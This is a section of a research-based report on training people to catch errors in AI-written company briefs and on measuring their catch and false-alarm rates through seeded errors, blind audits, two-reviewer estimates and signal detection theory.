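A course can also make people more suspicious without making them better at telling errors from correct claims. Suppose the reviewer who caught 7 of the 10 wrong claims in the company brief and wrongly flagged 10 of the 190 correct ones takes a course, then catches 8 but wrongly flags 60. The catch rate has risen by ten percentage points, but the reviewer has raised 50 more false alarms. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, argues that a test has to measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether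 they leave correct output alone. Few studies of training measure both.

| Kind of training | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| General lessons | No clear rise after a short text; a longer workshop improved related habits | Rose after a short text |
| Warnings | Mixed results, better for specific warnings than for general ones | Seldom measured |
| Teaching where a system fails | People predicted failures better on average, but worse in some subjects | Not measured separately |
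| Practice on known errors | Rose, but only for the kind of error practised | Not measured |

### General lessons on how AI works

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

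Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with error-free ones scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to the medical site NEJM Clinician.

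Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows that training did not remove the effect of wrong advice. Training may still have reduced it, since untrained physicians might have lost 30 points instead of 14. The gap probably reflects both over-reliance on wrong advice and the benefit of correct advice in the other group. Separating the effects of training, wrong advice and correct advice would require also testing untrained physicians with both kinds of advice and some physicians with no AI.

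Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by a practice case with a chatbot. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so students could apparently tell that it had changed their minds but not whether it had improved their answers. The exercise had no untrained group for comparison.

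Two school studies compared trained and untrained pupils, with different results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their final year to read one of two texts. The full text explained how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of its mistakes. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The other text was a brief general introduction. All the pupils then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

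| | Full text | Brief introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Right decisions overall | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The rise in false alarms was statistically significant, unlike the rise in the catch rate. A plausible explanation is that the text simply made pupils distrust ChatGPT more in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because general distrust should also have led pupils to reject more wrong answers. But pupils did reject slightly more of them, and with groups of 19 and 17, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase of seven points.

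Pupils who rejected a wrong answer also often failed to identify the right one. They rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer 69 times, but then picked the correct one from four options only 22 times (32%), when guessing would give 25%. Similarly, a reviewer who rightly distrusts a figure but can't work out the true one needs the filing to correct it.

However, Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. It is unclear why the results differ, but Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier research.

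*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, then discussed faulty answers as a class. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, 76 workshop pupils and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot.

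Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed, like a request for a region's revenue that doesn't name the year. Workshop pupils used the incomplete prompts less often than other pupils did (51.5% against 66.7%), and when they used one, they asked a follow-up question more often (59.2% against 27.9%). They also distinguished more sharply between complete and incomplete prompts when judging the chatbot's answers. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

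| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | A few minutes' reading | Two hours, mostly explained through examples and practice |
| Assignment | Pupils at random | Whole classes, by timetable |
| Test | Immediately after | Two days later |
| Pupil's task | Use or reject a fixed answer | Question a chatbot, then write an answer |
| Main measures | Wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected | Prompts accepted, answers judged, follow-up questions asked |

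Practice may explain the better result, but so may the extra time, the younger pupils or the easier task. Asking a follow-up question takes a few seconds and much less thought than detecting a flaw in a mathematical argument. The classes may also have differed from the start, and the analysis left out 27 workshop pupils who were absent on the day of the test.

The workshop study also does not report how often pupils caught false claims. To protect pupils' privacy, the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they used prompt quality as a stand-in for answer quality. They did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources or test whether pupils did so. For document review, the study suggests that people can learn to notice an incomplete answer and ask for more, but it doesn't show that they would have found the swapped percentages in the brief.

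People's ratings of their own AI skills are a poor way to judge a course. In the workshop study, questionnaire scores did not predict how pupils behaved or how well they did. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research led by Aalto University in Finland, in which 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by four points. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. An experiment with 452 people confirmed the results. The link between AI knowledge and overconfidence is a correlation, so it does not show that lessons cause overconfidence.

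### Warnings

Warnings are the easiest kind of training to provide, but further experiments add to the evidence that general warnings work poorly. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on sorting images and deliberately made the advice worse as the experiments went on. According to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the work, urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

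A warning that names a specific weakness helps people decide what to check. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text explaining that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data significantly reduced over-reliance. If the warning on the company brief were "This system often takes figures from the wrong year's column", the reviewer would know to check the column headings, whereas "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't help them choose which of 200 claims to look up.

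### Teaching where a system fails

A specific warning is useful only if it is accurate and covers enough of the system's errors. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues automated the search for patterns in a model's errors. Their software grouped the questions a model got wrong, described what each group had in common and taught users these descriptions. This helped people working with an image-recognition model, but not people answering exam questions with GPT-3.5-turbo. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why the method didn't help the second group.

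They first asked whether there were any patterns worth teaching, and used two measures to decide. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within a group:

coverage = wrong items in the group / all wrong items

The error ratio compares wrong and correct items within the group:

error ratio = wrong items in the group / correct items in the group

Suppose 20 of the brief's 200 claims concern regional shares, and 6 of the brief's 10 errors are among those 20. The pattern "regional shares" has a coverage of 6/10, or 60%, and an error ratio of 6 errors to 14 correct claims, or 0.43. If the brief contains 100 figures of all kinds and 9 are wrong, the broader pattern "figures" has a coverage of 90% but an error ratio of only 9/91, or 0.10, because it also includes many more correct claims.

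Stringham and colleagues considered a pattern worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least one item in three was wrong. On a collection of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%, so someone who learned it perfectly would have had no help with almost nine-tenths of the model's errors. The researchers left out one type of problem with 0% accuracy, which would have been an obvious thing to teach.

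The 0.5 threshold suits someone deciding whether to use the AI at all. A document reviewer can look things up, so a much lower ratio, such as the 0.10 for "figures", is still useful.

The second possible cause was that the software described the patterns badly. Stringham and colleagues compared its descriptions with known patterns on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Descriptions from the 2023 experiment's method never averaged above 3.25, and descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. Showing GPT-4o all the failed questions and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with average scores of up to 4.47. Participants in the original experiment may therefore have learned vague or misleading rules.

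The third was that Mozannar and colleagues measured success by whether people answered more questions correctly with the AI's help. Someone may know that the AI is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the descriptions from the 2023 experiment, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 people got better at predicting where the AI would fail.

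The average combines very different results across subjects. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. They were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They saw the same questions both times, and there was no untaught comparison group, so familiarity with the questions may explain part of the gain.

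A team that checks company briefs can avoid some of these problems by logging the errors it finds and counting how often each kind occurs. It should keep a separate log for each AI system and repeat the count after an update, since a reviewer who has learned the old pattern of errors may look in the wrong place.

### Practice on known errors

The best evidence for practice comes from simulated control rooms. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and suggested a diagnosis. The students could check both by calling up tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

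The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults. After each 20-minute unit, an experimenter told everyone how many faults they had detected.

During the test, the aid eventually missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed it too, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%, so experiencing one real failure had helped the first group more than the warning had. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the percentages are rough, but the initial difference was statistically significant.

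The practice did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid raised a correct alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tested the reverse. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded. In a document, a missed alarm resembles an omission and a wrong diagnosis resembles a false claim. Practice on wrong numbers may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a missing lawsuit.

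A larger experiment found that practice can make people less likely to follow wrong advice if the practice includes some. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students use a similar simulation. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When another came at the end, two of these students (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine (20.4%) of those who had seen only correct diagnoses. The researchers had told everyone to cross-check every diagnosis, so a single experience of a wrong one again had some effect beyond that of the warning.

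Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had called up all the information that contradicted it, but four of those five seemed to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A reviewer could likewise open the right page of a filing and still miss the error, which is another reason for trainees to write down what the page shows before they look back at the brief.

Neither experiment measured how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so the gain could have come with more false alarms. Both tested students within hours of the practice, on faults that a few readings could confirm or rule out, so they don't show whether the benefit lasts for weeks or extends to documents.

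### Losing the skill of checking

Reviewers may also get worse at finding errors if an AI system does the searching for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one direct study of this in medicine. When doctors examined the colon without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may have contributed to the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that there is still little evidence on whether AI improves or erodes doctors' colonoscopy skills over time.

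An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to document checking. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and gave new ratings. They then judged new items without help. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong.

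The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 points while people were using it. But on the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the drop came from a lower catch rate, meaning that people accepted more fake items as real. The false alarm rate held steady.

The 15-point fall is the difference between the tests that followed the chatbot in the first and last sessions, but MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a fall from performance before the study started. On the items people judged before they used the chatbot, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). This pattern fits tiredness, or a habit of relying on the chatbot that wears off between sessions, at least as well as a lasting loss of skill. The study also had no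 group that did the same tasks without AI, so people may simply have lost interest over the month.

Rani and colleagues then compared conversations associated with better and worse unaided performance. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, such as what in the picture looked odd, people tended to detect more fakes on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), although they did slightly worse during the conversation (−0.18). When it asked how confident they were, they tended to do worse afterwards (−0.42). In the MIT News article, Danry describes this as the difference between AI that "asks" and AI that "tells", roles the article calls coach and crutch.

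This idea is reasonable, but the support for it is weak. The researchers did not assign people to different styles of conversation, and they tested many styles, so a few correlations of this size would likely appear by chance. Guiding questions also correlated more strongly (0.46) with how well people did before the conversation. Perhaps people who were already good at spotting fakes led the chatbot to ask more guiding questions.

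*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a similar comparison in programming, from an Anthropic study in which learners who handed coding tasks to AI scored 17% lower on comprehension, while those who used it to ask about concepts scored above 65%. Here too, learners who ask about concepts may differ in other ways from those who don't. A cautious team would still have trainees work out an answer before seeing the AI's, and would do some of its regular checks without AI help.

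### A training design

The training design below is for people who will check company briefs. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on document reviewers. Only practice on planted errors has direct experimental support, and that support comes from the simulations.

1. *Own attempt (indirect evidence).* The trainee gets the filing first, calculates the regional shares and lists what a brief should mention, and only then opens the AI-written brief. This practises the skill that an AI reviewer could erode. In the trial with physicians by Everett and colleagues, judging first did not improve final scores, but that trial did not test it as a way to learn.

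2. *Realistic seeded errors of each type (direct evidence from simulations).* A set of eight short briefs could contain two errors of each of the seven types described at the start of the report, from fabrications to answers to the wrong question. The best source is the team's own log of errors that the AI system really made. An invented error should change as little as possible, for example by moving one figure to the wrong year, so that the trainee can't spot it by its style. Someone has to check every other claim as well, because the AI system may have added errors of its own. The briefs should carry a clear label in the team's files so that none reaches a client.

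3. *Immediate feedback against the reference standard (partial evidence).* After each brief, the trainee sees every error, including the missed ones, beside the line of the filing that exposes it. The trainee then records whether they never opened the source, opened it and misread it, or saw the conflict and explained it away. Each of these needs a different remedy. The evidence is only partial because Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment combined feedback with payment.

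4. *Correct items mixed in (no direct evidence).* Most claims should be right, and two of the eight briefs should contain no errors at all. The trainee loses credit for flagging a correct claim, just as for missing a wrong one, because the Estonian pupils show how easily a lesson can increase the rejection of right answers. Early sessions can contain many errors to give enough practice, but later ones should come closer to the real error rate, because people who have got used to frequent errors may flag too much.

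5. *Later retest (no direct evidence).* Several weeks afterwards, the trainee checks new briefs about other companies, without AI help. None of the experiments that compared trained and untrained people waited longer than two days, so how long any benefit lasts is unknown. The team should record results by type of error (the next section explains how to score them). If a trainee still catches wrong numbers but has started to miss omissions, the next practice session should concentrate on omissions.

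## Measuring whether errors are caught

Suppose two reviewers check different company briefs, each containing 200 claims, and each reviewer approves 196. The first brief contains four wrong claims, and its reviewer flags exactly those. The second contains ten, and its reviewer misses them all and flags four correct claims instead. The two reviews look identical if we count only approvals.

Review time is only slightly more informative. Nobody can look up 200 claims in five minutes, so a very short review has probably failed, but a long one can fail too if the reviewer spends an hour checking claims against the wrong column of a table. Reviewers' confidence is no more informative. In the CSIRO experiment, people who saw AI explanations missed far more errors than people who had the full article, but were about equally confident.

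Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors with planted misbehaviour. None of these companies has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

To measure what share of errors reviewers catch, a team needs to know about the errors they miss. It can plant errors in the work, search for errors in work that reviewers have accepted, or estimate how many were missed by comparing what two reviewers find separately.

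### Seeded errors

If a team plants 40 known errors in its briefs and reviewers catch 26, the catch rate is 65%. The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 78%, so this test can't distinguish a review that catches half of all errors from one that catches three-quarters. Catching 104 of 160 planted errors would also give 65%, but with a narrower interval of 57% to 72%.

The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers found 13 real errors in the same briefs, and they catch real errors at the same 65% rate, the briefs contained 13/0.65 = 20 real errors and 7 remain. The two ends of the interval give about 4 and 13 remaining errors.

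Airports test on a large scale whether their screeners notice threats. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes software that inserts X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the fake image.

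At one European airport, software showed 728 screeners about 1.2 million fake threats over four years. Screeners who spotted more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. But screeners caught a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the fake threats, so the software's scores overstated how well they would do against a real threat.

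The researchers needed roughly 100 fake threats per screener to get scores reliable enough to compare groups. For decisions about one person, they recommend a higher standard of reliability, which required between 159 and 324 fake threats. A team that plants 40 errors can therefore learn something about its review process, but it shouldn't use the results to rank its reviewers.

Seeded errors give too high a catch rate if they are easier to spot than natural ones. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one in six projected threats lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to see. The effect was small. The researchers estimate that without these odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

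Errors planted in documents can have giveaways too. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer that looked up a single figure picked the planted error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice, so something in the drafts must have hinted at the error. Litvak had to discard his first set of planted errors because AI models found them too easily, and he made harder ones partly by deleting text. A team can reduce the problem by planting errors copied from its own log.

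That log goes out of date as AI systems improve. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which people checked faces that a recognition system had wrongly matched. At the system's strictest setting, the share of wrong matches that people noticed fell by more than half. A stricter system lets fewer errors through, but the remaining errors involve faces that look more alike. Errors from last year's AI system may likewise be too easy a test for people who review this year's.

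Planting too many errors also raises the catch rate, because people find more of them when they are common. The airport aimed for fake threats in 2.9% of bags. To test AI reviewers, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) split 12 errors across three copies of each scientific paper, four per copy, and added a clean copy to measure false alarms. Pistillo and colleagues note that even when errors are few, people who suspect a test may check more carefully than usual.

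Telling reviewers immediately whether an item they flagged was planted can mislead them. Buser and colleagues warn that a baggage screener who learns that a suspicious item is not one of the fakes may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A reviewer who hears that a doubtful figure is not a planted error could likewise assume that the figure is correct, so it is better to have someone check the figure before telling the reviewer.

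To keep planted errors away from users, the team should put them only in a copy of the brief and lock the original. A label on the copy would reveal the test, so someone outside the review keeps a list of every planted error and its location. The team enters reviewers' corrections of real errors in the original, which is the only version it may release. Before release, software compares the outgoing file with the list and blocks release if any planted text remains. Someone must also check the original claims that the planted errors replaced, because reviewers did not see those claims in the copy. The team then deletes the copies.

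### Blind audits

A blind audit uses errors that the AI system actually made, so nobody has to guess what a realistic error looks like. The team draws a random sample of claims that reviewers accepted, and an auditor checks each one against the filing without seeing the reviewer's notes or any AI reviewer's comments. Adding some rejected claims keeps the auditor from assuming that reviewers accepted every claim in the sample.

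Suppose reviewers accept 10,000 claims in a month, and an auditor checks 400 of them and finds 6 wrong. The escaped error rate is 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 3.2%. About 150 wrong claims therefore got through, though the number could be from 70 to 320. If reviewers correctly flagged 350 other errors that month, their catch rate was 350/(350 + 150), or about 70%.

Audits become expensive when errors are rare. The middle column below is the rule of three in reverse.

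| Share of accepted claims that are wrong | Audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Audits to estimate the rate to within half its value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About 290 |
| 1% | 299 | About 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 15,000 |

At one minute per claim, auditing 1,500 claims takes 25 hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, a team would need to audit about 4,700 claims before the change and another 4,700 after it. These figures assume that errors are independent, so the sample should come from many briefs, not every claim in a few. When errors are this rare, seeding is more practical, since 40 planted errors provide 40 tests of whether reviewers catch them.

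Auditing accepted claims can't reveal omissions. To find them, the auditor has to sample whole briefs and check the filings for anything relevant the briefs left out.

The July 2026 study *EduPanel* shows why the auditor should not see the AI's comments. Twelve experts rated teaching videos on a five-point scale, first alone and then with an AI system's ratings and reasons. The main reference standard came from a researcher who had read the AI's comments. AI help reduced the experts' average error by 0.14 points measured against that standard, but by 0.05 to 0.10 points measured against standards based only on the ratings experts gave before seeing the AI's. The AI's influence on the main standard probably made its help look more useful than it was.

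A team can combine audits and seeding. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a test of an AI system that looks for mistakes in published papers. People checked every mistake the system flagged in 60 papers to see how many were real. Checking flags could not show how many mistakes the system missed, so the researchers also planted 90 mistakes in copies of other papers to measure this.

### Two independent reviewers

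A team can also estimate the number of remaining errors without planting any or naming an auditor. Suppose two people review the same set of briefs separately. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If so, the second reviewer's 15 errors are half of the total:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

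Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain. Biologists have long used the same calculation to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals they catch again.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derived a more accurate formula for the number missed. In this example it gives

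(20 − 10 + 1) × (15 − 10 + 1) / 10 = 6.6

with a standard deviation of about 5. There could easily be no errors left, or 15.

That may still be enough to decide whether to check again. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared several such estimates by simulating thousands of software inspections. The best one led to better decisions about repeating an inspection than the usual practice of never repeating it. In the example, the reviewers found about 25 of 30 errors, or 83%. That would be enough for a team that wants to catch 70% of errors, but a team that wants to catch 95% should check again.

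The method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose the briefs also contained 10 omissions that neither reviewer noticed. The counts would still be 20, 15 and 10 and the estimate 30, but the true total would be 40. Errors that are hard for both reviewers to find barely affect the counts, so the estimate is too low. Webster and Kemp therefore treat the result as a lower bound when some items are harder to find than others. A team can partly correct for this by estimating wrong numbers and omissions separately, if it has enough of each.

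The reviewers must also work independently. If they share notes, they will find more of the same errors and the estimate will be too low. If one concentrates on figures and the other on citations, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high. False alarms must be removed from the counts first, because any that only one reviewer reports will raise the estimate.

*Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested several capture-recapture estimates on natural defects in software requirements from a university course. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but they still helped show whether a document needed another inspection.

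### Telling right from wrong, and willingness to flag

A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on how well they can tell wrong claims from right ones and partly on how readily they flag anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each claim looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, that wrong claims look more suspicious on average, and that the reviewer flags every claim above some level of suspicion. The quantity d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong claims and for right ones, measured in standard deviations:

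d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who flags claims at random has a d′ of 0. The second quantity, the criterion c, shows where the reviewer draws the line:

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

The *EduPanel* researchers replaced some of the AI's ratings with wrong ones, at least two points off. They had told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. The researchers later discarded 8 of the 34 planted errors as invalid, which is a reminder to verify planted errors as well. Experts disagreed with the remaining 26 in 44% of judgements and with correct AI ratings in 10%. That gives

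d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

and a c of about 0.7. The experts could tell good ratings from bad ones to some extent, but they flagged sparingly.

The company brief has 10 wrong claims and 190 correct ones. Suppose reviewers with the same ability checked it and then received a warning that made them more suspicious.

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Errors caught | False alarms |
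|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | 4.4 | 19 |
| After the warning | 68% | 25% | 1.1 | 6.8 | 47.5 |
| With better discrimination instead | 68% | 10% | 1.7 | 6.8 | 19 |

The warning raises the catch rate by 24 points only because these reviewers flag more of everything. This can still be worthwhile if a missed error would do serious harm. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an organisation that loses its automated checker and has to rely on people who are out of practice. Its catch rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6% when it accepts false alarms on 20% of correct items instead of 5%, with no gain in skill.

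A warning can sometimes also help people tell correct AI answers from wrong ones. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), people answered questions with the help of an AI system that sometimes gave false information. With a standard warning, their accuracy rose from 56% to 69% when the AI's answer was badly wrong, but fell from 100% to 97% when it was correct, a drop that could be due to chance. With a tailored warning, accuracy was 81% and 100%, respectively.

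AI reviewers can also reject more correct work without catching more errors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, whether or not a recommendation came with an account of how another AI had checked it. But as that account became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

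How readily reviewers should flag claims depends on the AI system's accuracy as well as on the cost of errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used a signal detection model to show that people do better by accepting more advice when the AI is more accurate than they are, and less when it is not. After a major update to the AI system, a team should therefore reconsider how readily its reviewers flag claims.

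Small tests give imprecise values of d′. With 100 wrong and 100 correct items, Gan and Gan put the standard error at about 0.25 in their example, so a rise in d′ from 1.1 to 1.4 could easily be chance. Increasing the correct items to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16. If a reviewer catches every error or raises no false alarms, the formula gives an infinite d′. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the usual remedy, which is to add half an item to the number flagged and one to the total. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5/11, or 95%.

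### From noticing an error to correcting it

The experts in the *EduPanel* study seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, revising 21% where the researchers had planted an error and 17% where the AI was right. The researchers conclude that experts often recognised a bad AI rating without acting on it. But a low revision rate is not in itself a failure, because an expert who had already given a sound rating was right to keep it when the AI's was wrong.

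In document review, by contrast, doing nothing leaves the AI's claim in the brief. A reviewer who doubts the 70% figure but doesn't change it has let the error through. The team should therefore count the errors that remain in the released version as well as those reviewers noticed.

### What to record and when to change something

For each review, the team should record the AI system and version, the number of claims, every flag and whether the filing confirmed it, the type of error, and whether the released brief contained the correction. For each test, the team should also record how many errors it planted or how many claims it audited. The table lists results that should lead to a change.

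| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| Two auditors read the same page and disagree about whether a claim is wrong | The standard: reword the criterion or choose a better source |
| Reviewers catch errors when someone gives them the right page, but miss them in ordinary work | The interface: show the passage beside the claim |
| The catch rate falls on days with more briefs | The workload: send fewer briefs to each reviewer |
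| Reviewers have the right page and enough time, but keep missing one type of error | The training: practise on that type |
| The catch rate and the false alarm rate rise together while d′ stays the same | The instructions: replace a general warning with a specific one, unless the extra catches are worth the false alarms |
| Released briefs still contain errors that reviewers flagged | The workflow: block release until someone has resolved every flag |

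Before it sees the results, the team should decide which ones will trigger a change, and it should allow for chance. If reviewers catch 26 of 40 planted errors in spring and 22 of 40 in autumn, chance could easily explain the ten-percentage-point drop. But a single missed error in a critical claim is reason enough to find out how it got through, even if the overall rates look good.
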